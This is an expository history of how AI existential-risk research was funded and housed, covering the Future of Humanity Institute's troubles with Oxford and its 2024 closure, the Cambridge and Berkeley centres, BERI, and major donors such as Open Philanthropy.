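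Some restricted money did support FHI's work on AI. The Martin School's second grant was for research on long-range technological change, which suited Bostrom. It supported the research behind Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's widely quoted estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs. It also brought in Vincent Müller, who organised much of FHI's series of AI conferences. FHI held the first conference in January 2011. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

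Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that changed FHI's finances.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6m in general support in 2017 and announced a £13.3m award the next year. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the second award the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The two grants totalled £14.9m, more than three and a half times the £4.16m that FHI's main sources had provided up to 2016.

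The £13.3m was a maximum, of which only £6m was firmly committed at first. The rest was earmarked for recruiting staff. The funder's record, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. It lists $12,250,810 as committed, in figures Open Philanthropy last changed in January 2021. That was about £9.5m at the exchange rates of the time, so roughly £4m still depended on "successful hiring".

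Sandberg calls this money unrestricted, which describes the 2017 grant better than the 2018 one. The 2018 grant was for AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, and its largest parts paid for a training programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. FHI had chosen those subjects itself, so the restriction did little to limit its work.

FHI could receive the rest of the money only if it hired more people, and it could hire only through the faculty. Sandberg writes that a large part of the award remained unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to process appointments and later because it stopped appointments altogether. The amount left is unclear. An anonymous commenter under a forum post by Pablo (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, put the amount left in 2020 at £10m or more. That looks too high, since Open Philanthropy had committed only about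 £9.5m of the award and FHI had been spending for two years.

Open Philanthropy later gave FHI £1,298,023 to take on more research scholars, and its grants list also includes $939,263 for doctoral students. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Future of Humanity Institute* put Open Philanthropy's total at over $20m by July 2022, compared with nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FHI had gone from drawing on a mix of sources to relying almost entirely on one, but it did not close because that donor's money ran out.

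### Staff, contracts and pay

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. They worked in Littlegate House, an office building where people squeezed desks into every available space. Some of the growth came from the Research Scholars Programme, led from 2018 by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at FHI to learn and find a subject. Bostrom did not require his researchers to teach, and they faced less pressure to publish in journals as the funding improved.

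Most jobs were fixed-term contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends this arrangement, saying that dismissing somebody at Oxford is "basically impossible" and that short contracts allowed FHI to take a chance on unusual candidates and let the job lapse if it didn't work out. He guesses that about 30 per cent of the people FHI hired were offered the chance to stay on. He also thinks the system favoured people who loved the work over those who wanted a career.

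The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to this in the discussion under Pablo's post. He pointed out that few mid-career academics will leave a permanent job for a two-year contract, particularly if they have families, and that this doesn't make them careerists. Another reader worried about the effect on people's mental health. Both objections are fair. Young people can most easily accept a 70 per cent chance of having to leave, and the policy probably helps explain why FHI depended so heavily on a few senior figures who stayed for most of its existence.

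The faculty limited whom FHI could appoint. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose subject belonged to another faculty. He adds that the rules all but excluded people without a conventional academic career, such as a postdoctoral job at an elite university, and sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. But Ough reports that FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the barrier must have applied mainly to senior posts and to people without the usual credentials. Sandberg, a neuroscientist with a doctorate, was hired after explaining his subject to a panel of faculty staff in 2005.

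Oxford's pay scales applied to everyone. Bostrom told Ough that a Yale Law School graduate had arrived as an unpaid intern, done office chores and eventually taken a junior administrative job that paid "next to nothing". The graduate was Carrick Flynn. He and other administrators could have earned far more elsewhere, and FHI relied on their willingness to work extreme hours. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, at times worked 21 or 22 hours a day. Flynn confirmed this in a comment on Pablo's post and regretted that colleagues praised such sacrifices, which had damaged people's health and family lives.

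### How relations with the faculty broke down

Flynn also came up with FHI's best-known joke, a unit of work called "the Oxford". One Oxford equals the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took him to get a small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had both approved it.

According to Ough, the faculty in turn reproached FHI staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Each lapse was minor, but someone in a small office had to deal with it.

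The faculty and FHI also had different priorities. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals that other scholars would cite, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom thought the faculty hired as if it would be teaching ancient philosophy forever, while he wanted to be able to change direction quickly. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

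Ough reports that in 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many staff suggested some form of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. A freeze on both hiring and fundraising began in late 2020. Sandberg blames the faculty for it, while Ough writes that the university imposed it.

Ough reports that negotiation occasionally eased the freeze, and Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3,121,861 for research scholars in 2021. However, FHI could make only limited use of money for scholars while it could not freely admit new ones. Open Philanthropy also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, which kept that money out of the university's accounts.

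The delays also affected research. Jan Kulveit had led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and a donor offered to pay for a worldwide version. Much of the money would have paid for software engineers from outside Oxford. The university could not easily accept a grant on those terms, and the expansion never happened.

In 2021 FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to set up the program, which studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The freeze gave its staff a strong reason to go, since they could take their research, contacts and much of their reputation with them.

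Bostrom's institute then tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. A donor can reasonably ask how a university will spend its gift, but here Open Philanthropy was taking sides in a dispute between a faculty and one of its own units.

Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but had set FHI back "administratively by about a year".

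By then FHI had moved to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. University regulations barred FHI's staff from using the building's nap room, which was open to the charities' staff. Singh left in June 2022, when the institute had shrunk back to its size when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. FHI's staff also lost the ability to update their own website that year.

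### Suspension, rescue plans and closure

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996 to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to enhance human beings through technology. In it he had claimed, in a blunt sentence he said he liked, that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur when describing how others would hear that sentence. Émile Torres, a former supporter of Bostrom's ideas turned critic, had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to be published. He apologised and repudiated what he had written. He also wrote that he lacked the expertise to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, which some readers, including some FHI staff, thought made the apology worse.

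*Investigation launched into Oxford don's racist email*, in the student newspaper The Oxford Blue, reported that Oxford had opened an investigation into Bostrom. The university also suspended him, which barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. His staff asked the university what would happen to them, but by Ough's account officials refused to discuss it because it was a matter for the director. The investigation ended on 10 August 2023. Bostrom (2023) added an extract from the outcome to his apology. In the extract, the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted that his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

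FHI's senior staff had been trying to resolve the institute's difficulties throughout these years. They considered having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute. They also considered joining one of Oxford's self-governing colleges, and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. Some suspected the philosophers of blocking the transfer, although Ough found no proof.

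They could also have left the university, as the governance team had, but many were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Cotton-Barratt later said that FHI had drawn on Oxford's prestige and given back more than it took. People who had built their careers on that prestige had reason to hesitate. Bostrom seems to have prepared for a departure anyway. The Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company where he is now principal researcher, was registered in August 2023 with a member of FHI's circle as its director.

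Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing, when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Toby Ord, one of its longest-serving researchers, posted a notice attributing the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, as quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down*. Bostrom told Ough that the closure was a relief and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

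### Who was responsible?

Flynn said that "FHI died because Oxford killed it", and the basic facts partly support him. FHI had a willing donor and plenty of applicants, but it shrank because it could not take the money or hire the people. Universities rarely turn down grants that cover their own staffing costs and often contribute to overheads, and Chappell called a ban on fundraising extremely unusual. The faculty must have had a serious reason for it, though not necessarily a good one.

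Oxford has never said publicly why it closed FHI. The philosophy blog Daily Nous, in a report reposted as *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, noted that outsiders did not know whether the cause was staffing, administration, funding or the research itself. The university told Ough only that it regularly reviews how best to organise research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Bostrom says officials privately gave him a more specific reason, a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

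That reason is more plausible than it sounds. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award allowed FHI to spend up to £4.5m a year, more than six times its annual income in 2013 and 2014. The institute grew larger than the faculty that housed it, yet the faculty's administrators still had to process every contract and grant. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had outgrown its hole. Another participant had heard that the main problem was hiring junior people too quickly for the governance team and the Research Scholars Programme. Somebody who knew more about the dispute replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the explanation, so the claim about hiring deserves little weight.

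But lack of capacity doesn't explain why nobody fixed the problem, because Open Philanthropy was ready to pay for administrators and three years passed between the freeze and the decision not to renew contracts. Criticism from FHI's own people is especially credible here, since most of them had good reason to defend the institute. Sandberg writes in the final report that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality". He also admits that staff several times badly misjudged how the rest of the university would take their messages.

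Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who spent four years managing FHI's dealings with the faculty and later ran CSER, was harsher. He expected that Bostrom's mishandling of the relationship was "the single biggest" cause of the closure. He wrote that FHI suffered heavily in his time for being uncooperative, although he had repaired relations with both the faculty and the Martin School for a while. He left years before the freeze, so he is a better witness to how the trouble began than to how it ended. Cotton-Barratt's letter fills part of that gap, since he made much the same complaint in 2021.

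Other critics blamed Bostrom's leadership more generally. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, a forum post that followed the apology, alleged that his micromanagement had driven out five to ten administrators in a decade. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that his stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political setting. That stubbornness may have protected FHI's research from conventional demands, but FHI could have filed its risk assessments without giving up its unusual subjects.

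The 1996 email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before Bostrom published it. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had not influenced the closure, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him. The affair must still have hurt FHI, because it removed the institute's only authorised negotiator for seven months and made FHI less attractive to colleges or faculties that might have taken it in. FHI had also suffered by association in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to effective altruism, turned out to be a fraudster.

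On this evidence, the most likely causes of the freeze that ended the institute are growth that the faculty could not handle and years of neglect by FHI's leaders. It is unclear whether the faculty also acted out of hostility, because almost everyone who has described the dispute worked for FHI, and the philosophers who made the decisions have not given their side.

### The Global Priorities Institute

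The best evidence of the faculty's attitude is its treatment of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which it hosted at the same time. GPI opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, and moved into Trajan House alongside FHI. Like FHI, it had close ties to effective altruism and published on existential risk and AI. GPI could still recruit while FHI could not, so the faculty did not object to these subjects in themselves or to effective altruism.

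The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) stayed much closer to normal academic life than FHI did. Its researchers worked in philosophy, economics and later psychology, and aimed to publish in the leading journals in each. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. Her successor, Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that Greaves had built up a community of academics interested in the field. The institute's *History of GPI* lists achievements that any philosophy faculty would understand, including 20 workshops and two series of memorial lectures. Graduates of its economics training scheme were accepted by universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

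Ough therefore pointed to GPI as an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI was still open when his book went to press in June 2025, but it closed at the end of July. Its history page gives no reason, and a loss of funding or a decision by its own staff would explain the closure as well as faculty opposition would. The closure still weakens the idea that conventional scholarship would have secured FHI's future, since GPI lasted seven years and FHI lasted nearly nineteen despite its quarrels.

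The university is still pursuing the subject. Within four months of closing FHI, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and closer ties to classical philosophy. Several former FHI staff remain in the city but work outside the university. By 2025, Ord and some former colleagues had joined Forethought, an Oxford research charity with no university affiliation.

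## How did Cambridge and Berkeley come to host AI risk centres?

FHI began with a rich donor and a postdoctoral fellow. At Cambridge and Berkeley, professors with permanent posts and international reputations publicly backed the subject before most of the money came. These founders risked less than Bostrom had because they would keep their jobs if the grants stopped, although the researchers they hired on short contracts would not.

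### Price, Rees and Tallinn

The philosopher Huw Price met Jaan Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, a few months before Price took up the Bertrand Russell chair at Cambridge. They shared a taxi, and Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price tells the story in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, and adds that when he later took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand because he had helped create Skype.

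Trinity and two Cambridge philosophers, Hugh Mellor and Jane Heal, had made particularly large gifts to endow Price's chair permanently, according to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*, so his salary did not depend on the outcome of this meeting. The third founder, Martin Rees, was Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, and had warned for a decade that new technology might end civilisation. CSER's *About us* quotes a statement in which the three founders said they wanted to direct a little of the university's talent to the subject, along with some of the reputation it owed to its "scientific pre-eminence".

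They announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in November 2012, when it had no premises, research staff or long-term funding. Price then asked FHI to apply for academic grants with him. In January 2013 the two groups asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", to be led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. CSER had expected to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014 if the bid succeeded. Stephen Hawking and several other well-known scientists joined CSER's advisory board.

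Until then, CSER relied on seed funding from Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was working for FHI, became CSER's acting manager in 2013 through a buyout, in which CSER paid FHI for part of his time. FHI used the money to hire part-time help with the work he had put aside. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), an existing Cambridge institute, agreed to host CSER and handle practical matters. Tallinn's gift also paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time spent seeking further grants.

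The European bid passed two rounds and failed in the last. CSER reported the rejection in a notice that also welcomed two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation. Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and had worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Their gifts were to cover another year of events, publicity and grant-writing. CSER published no amounts for these gifts or for Tallinn's, but together they evidently weren't enough to pay for a research team. Famous names had brought the centre a host, an advisory board and a few private donors, but not a large competitive grant.

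### The first researchers and the Templeton grant

CSER (2015) advertised its first research jobs that March, for up to four full-time postdoctoral researchers. Applicants could propose their own project or join one CSER had already planned, such as Dasgupta's work on the ethics of extreme technological risk. CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher*, the version of the advertisement for philosophers, describes a fixed-term job on a two-year project.

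The Singularity Institute had recruited mainly from its own readers, but CSER wanted people from outside that circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then executive director, argued in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)* that people in some disciplines had hardly encountered the idea of existential risk, and that some of them might have very relevant skills.

The new researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. Ó hÉigeartaigh had become a Cambridge employee only that April, according to staff dates in *Existential Risk*, a case study the university submitted to Britain's national research assessment.

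A much larger project began the following month. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton set up, awarded Cambridge $2,744,668, or about $915,000 a year, for the three years from October 2015 to September 2018. Price was the project's director. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* mentions both AI and biotechnology and gives no breakdown, so only part of the sum counts as money for AI risk. The foundation listed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests it did not fit any of the main funding programmes.

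CSER used the Templeton money to advertise four more posts that autumn. In the first round it had invited applicants' own ideas, but now it needed people to do specific work it had promised a funder. CSER's *New positions and recent hires at the Centre for the Study* explains that it expected most recruits to have a doctorate or be close to finishing one, because "we are building up our academic brand within a traditional university". Candidates with equivalent experience in think tanks, government or industry could still apply. The full-time team later grew to fourteen.

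Under this policy, someone like Nate Soares, who was running MIRI within fifteen months of joining its research staff, would have had little chance at CSER. But it gave CSER a staff whose qualifications other academics could recognise. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew what happened when a host faculty had doubts, because he had spent four years dealing with Oxford's philosophers on FHI's behalf.

### The Leverhulme Centre

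Two months after the Templeton project began, Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust had awarded it £10m (a little over $15m) over ten years to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The grant was more than five times as large as Templeton's. The trust, a British charity that has funded academic research since the 1920s, had called for proposals based on "bold, disruptive thinking".

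Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER with help from CRASSH, but the new centre was separate from CSER, as CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) made clear. The grant therefore did not meet CSER's own need for money. Price became the new centre's director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, became his deputy. Three other universities joined as partners, with Bostrom leading the work at Oxford, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

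The Leverhulme centre had a wider brief than CSER's work on AI, which concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the safe long-term development of AI would be at the centre's core, but that it would also study nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. This breadth probably helped it win funding from Leverhulme, which supports most academic subjects. It also let computer scientists and lawyers work there without taking a view on superintelligence.

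At 2015 exchange rates, the grant was more than four times Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending that year. This comparison overstates the centre's relative size, because the grant had to cover ten years and much of the near-term work would fall outside his definition of the field. The four universities shared £1m a year. Russell's share was about $1.5m over the ten years, or a tenth of the total.

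Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the grant's great advantage was its length. FHI and CSER had hired people for two or three years at a time, and he hoped that talented researchers could now expect "lasting careers" in the subject. The centre planned about ten postdoctoral posts across the partner universities and other institutions. A ten-year grant allows a centre to renew contracts or replace people without finding a new donor each time, although postdoctoral jobs remain temporary.

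The centre took a long time to fill its posts, even after securing the money. It planned for an executive director to start in October 2016 and most researchers from April 2017, sixteen months after the announcement.

### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Russell did not want to announce a centre before he could pay for one. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records that he would not have done so without substantial new funding, and lists what he already had:

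| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust, over ten years | $1,500,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a US military research funder | $280,000 |

Russell had already committed most of this to his own research and students, or soon would. Open Philanthropy therefore gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years, an average of about $1.1m a year, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in August 2016. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5m to $2m in its first year and later about $7m a year, so the grant covered more than half of the estimated first-year budget but only about a sixth of the later one. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7m to $10m over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the outcome, because competition for those awards was fierce and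 a decision was months away.

Open Philanthropy was unsure whether CHAI would succeed. Its staff recorded a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2m a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. They were more certain about Russell, whom they considered more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority they knew.

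Russell's post in Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences mattered because computer science departments already train the people who build AI. Their professors can admit doctoral students, supervise theses on AI safety and recommend those students for jobs elsewhere in the field. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre of this kind would help students discover the subject and establish it as a normal part of machine learning. FHI, by contrast, had to hire technical researchers through a philosophy faculty, and Oxford philosophers were poorly placed to help anyone start a career in computer science.

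CHAI also started with senior researchers it didn't have to recruit. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan taught in Russell's department, and Tom Griffiths taught psychology and cognitive science at Berkeley. Four more collaborators were computer science professors at Cornell and Michigan. One of their planned topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. This was already a recognised technique in AI, so a student could write about it for an ordinary machine learning conference. Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs.

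The department was less useful for work that did not lead to papers. Young academics advance by publishing, so they have little reason to spend months tidying software or repeating somebody else's experiment. Hiring engineers to do this work meant going through the university's employment procedures, and a new charity offered CHAI a way to avoid them.

### How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative works

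Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in February 2017. Despite its name, BERI is independent of UC Berkeley. It hires people and buys things for academic research groups without charging them.

Universities have good reasons to control how staff spend money, but the controls are slow and suit routine purchases better than unusual ones, as FHI's staff found. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) says that academic institutions often have difficulty spending money flexibly on technical and administrative support.

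Critch quickly secured the $50,000 he first requested from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker. The fund's manager gave him all it had at the time, $14,838, and the rest came from a group of other donors and from money the manager had set aside for charity. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) acknowledges that the manager knew Critch, found the idea sensible and did little to check whether someone else would have paid.

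CHAI's website is an example of how BERI used such money. Smitha Milli, who was about to begin a doctorate at Berkeley, had built the site and was maintaining it herself. CHAI was trying to hire a web developer through the university but needed one sooner, so BERI lent it a developer already on contract. Milli or a colleague emailed him each change, and he usually made it the same day. BERI paid him from its donations, so CHAI did not have to put his bills through the university. In a grant proposal, BERI (2017) says that when a research group brings it a specific need, its executive director, Critch, consults advisers and considers how much the help would achieve and whether the group could get it elsewhere.

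BERI helped in a similar way when CHAI organised its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours. Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. For longer jobs, BERI usually hired people for a trial of about two months before offering them more work, which a university can rarely do.

In July 2017 BERI received $403,890 from Open Philanthropy, the exact amount it had requested for eighteen months of core costs ($162,490) and contractors for CHAI ($241,400). Open Philanthropy had given Berkeley $5.6m for CHAI less than a year earlier, and was now also paying BERI for services that Berkeley was slow to provide.

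Critch had an obvious conflict of interest. He ran BERI as a volunteer, for at most a day a week, and says on his website that he worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, so he was assessing requests from his own colleagues. His advisers provided some check, and the requests for the website and the workshop were too small for favouritism to matter much, but the sums soon grew.

In January 2019 BERI received $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI, as Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* (2019) records. Open Philanthropy then gave BERI $705,000 over two years, part of it for machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll, and $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it. Another $500,000 paid for interns' stipends, software and computing, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative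 CHAI Internships*. With the 2017 grant, these awards total almost $3m. Open Philanthropy's three grants for CHAI to the university itself, including a renewal in 2021, total $17.7m, so about one dollar in seven went through BERI. BERI had moved from running errands to supplying some of CHAI's researchers and equipment.

BERI has also worked for groups at Oxford, Stanford and MIT. By July 2023 it had provided more than $6m of support, and it listed equipment, software, food and taxi rides as typical purchases. *BERI is Hiring*, a deputy director's account of the job, explains that most of its staff work inside the research groups they support. BERI also made grants for a time. Tallinn gave its grants programme about $5m in December 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and BERI passed money to organisations including MIRI and the Center for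 Applied Rationality.

The best evidence that BERI makes a difference is an anonymous survey from January 2022, which it sent to 58 people in the groups it helped and which 28 answered. On average, respondents said that 35 per cent of the projects BERI had assisted would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54 per cent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their time. Only one reported that BERI had ever made a project harder. These figures are probably too favourable, because respondents were getting a free service they wanted to keep and fewer than half of those invited replied. The averages also count each respondent equally, regardless of how many projects they had. But the 54 per cent figure is plausible, because it matches what FHI's staff said about Oxford, and Open Philanthropy kept paying for the service after seeing several years of results.

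### The three centres compared

| | CSER | Leverhulme Centre | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Cambridge, in CRASSH | Cambridge, with support from CRASSH | Berkeley, in electrical engineering and computer sciences |
| Founders' posts | Price, professor of philosophy; Rees, Astronomer Royal; Tallinn, no academic post | Price; Ghahramani, professor of information engineering | Russell, professor of computer science |
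| Main early funders | Tallinn, amount unpublished; Templeton, $2.7m over three years | Leverhulme Trust, £10m over ten years | Open Philanthropy, $5.6m over five years |
| Early staff | Up to four postdocs advertised in March 2015 and four more posts that autumn; later a full-time team of fourteen | An executive director and about ten postdocs planned | Russell and seven senior collaborators, with students and postdocs |
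| Kind of tie | University centre employing researchers on fixed-term contracts | Separate university centre with partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley | Centre run by professors within their own department, with extra staff through BERI |

All three had much stronger ties to their universities than the Singularity Institute had to Stanford. The Cambridge centres needed new money for most of their research posts, while professors already on salary at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and students they would have supervised anyway, could do much of CHAI's work. CHAI could therefore survive a gap between grants more easily than CSER.

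### Where they stand in 2025 and 2026

In November 2023 Cambridge placed CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and the younger Centre for Human-Inspired AI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which had its own professional staff. Stephen Cave, a philosopher who had led the Leverhulme Centre, became the institute's director (CSER, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). Five months later Oxford closed FHI. Both universities had to decide what to do with small groups that depended on outside grants.

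In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* listed 53 names across all three centres, including 27 academic staff. Rachel Adams was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre. CSER, which still covers other subjects besides AI, had a new director, S.M. Amadae, and that month the University of Cambridge publicised her warning about a nuclear arms race and a course on nuclear weapons that it was helping to launch.

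CSER still relies on outside money for particular posts. *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, a CSER advertisement available in June 2026, offers a job on global risks and planetary health funded by the Grantham Foundation, an environmental charity. Effective altruist funders have given CSER less than one might expect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided a little over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. CSER does show some signs of a more secure position. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list kept by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), includes an assistant professor in global risk and resilience, a grade that Cambridge normally makes permanent after probation. Parts of the page may be out of date, because it still describes the Templeton project as current.

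The Leverhulme Centre's founding grant was meant to cover ten years, which ended in October 2026 if they ran from the centre's opening in October 2016. Any further work needs an extension or another funder. Ó hÉigeartaigh said at the outset that the founders would try to build longer-lasting support on top of the grant. The centre has also lost its original Oxford partner, FHI.

CHAI's main grant has also ended. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years from January 2021, or about $2.4m a year. That was more than twice the annual value of the founding grant but only a third of the budget Russell had once imagined. The centre belongs to the Berkeley AI Research Lab, a larger university group, and CHAI's *Progress Report* describes its supporters as independent donors who share its aims. The report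 covers the year to May 2023, and CHAI's website still featured it in August 2026, so outsiders have little recent information about the centre's finances.

BERI has grown far beyond its first client. In April 2026 it reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26m in grants in 2025. Many of the jobs are still small. For example, it was then recruiting an assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton, for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The initial term was six months, which would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000, and any extension depended on raising more money.

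## Who were the large donors, and what did dependence on them do?

By the end of 2017, one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, was supporting MIRI, FHI, CHAI and BERI. A decade earlier, the field's main donors had been Peter Thiel in California and James Martin in Oxford. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk became important donors in the years between.

### The donors and their reasons

Thiel thought that technological progress had stalled, and he wanted to fund people attempting something ambitious. Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces his early AI investments partly to Yudkowsky, who also helped connect him with DeepMind. Funding both the Singularity Institute and AI companies made sense while the institute still hoped to build a Friendly AI itself, but less so once the institute, by then called MIRI, was mainly warning about the technology.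 Thiel later rejected the cause, and he now considers attempts to restrain AI more dangerous than AI itself. MIRI had found other large donors by then, so losing him did it little visible harm.

Tallinn gave because he feared an AI catastrophe, a fear he had described to Huw Price in a Copenhagen taxi. He has been the steadiest of the early donors. Since 2019 he has given mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several recommenders help choose the recipients.

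Musk said he was following the experts when he gave $10m to FLI. He announced the gift after FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and many AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. He was already an adviser to CSER, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed the gift.

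Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 after comparing it with other causes. It reasoned that machines might match people at most mental tasks within the century and that few other funders were paying for safety research. It was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large benefit.

| Donor | Main recipients or channel | Known giving |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | About $1.6m |
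| Tallinn | MIRI, BERI's grants programme, Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $1.6m to MIRI, $5m to BERI, and most of the roughly $53m the fund gave to AI safety in its first five years |
| Musk | FLI | $10m |
| Open Philanthropy | Charities, universities and OpenAI | $196m for AI risk by December 2021 |

Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated the last figure in *Democratising Risk* by adding up the grants in the funder's database. They warned that some of these grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

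### How FLI turned Musk's gift into research grants

FLI set aside $6m of Musk's money for its first competition. It invited proposals for research projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting. Outside experts reviewed a first round of applications, FLI asked the better applicants for fuller proposals, and a panel chose the winners in late June 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, announced the results on 1 July. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, reported that 37 teams had won, out of almost 300 proposals, and would share about $7m over three years.

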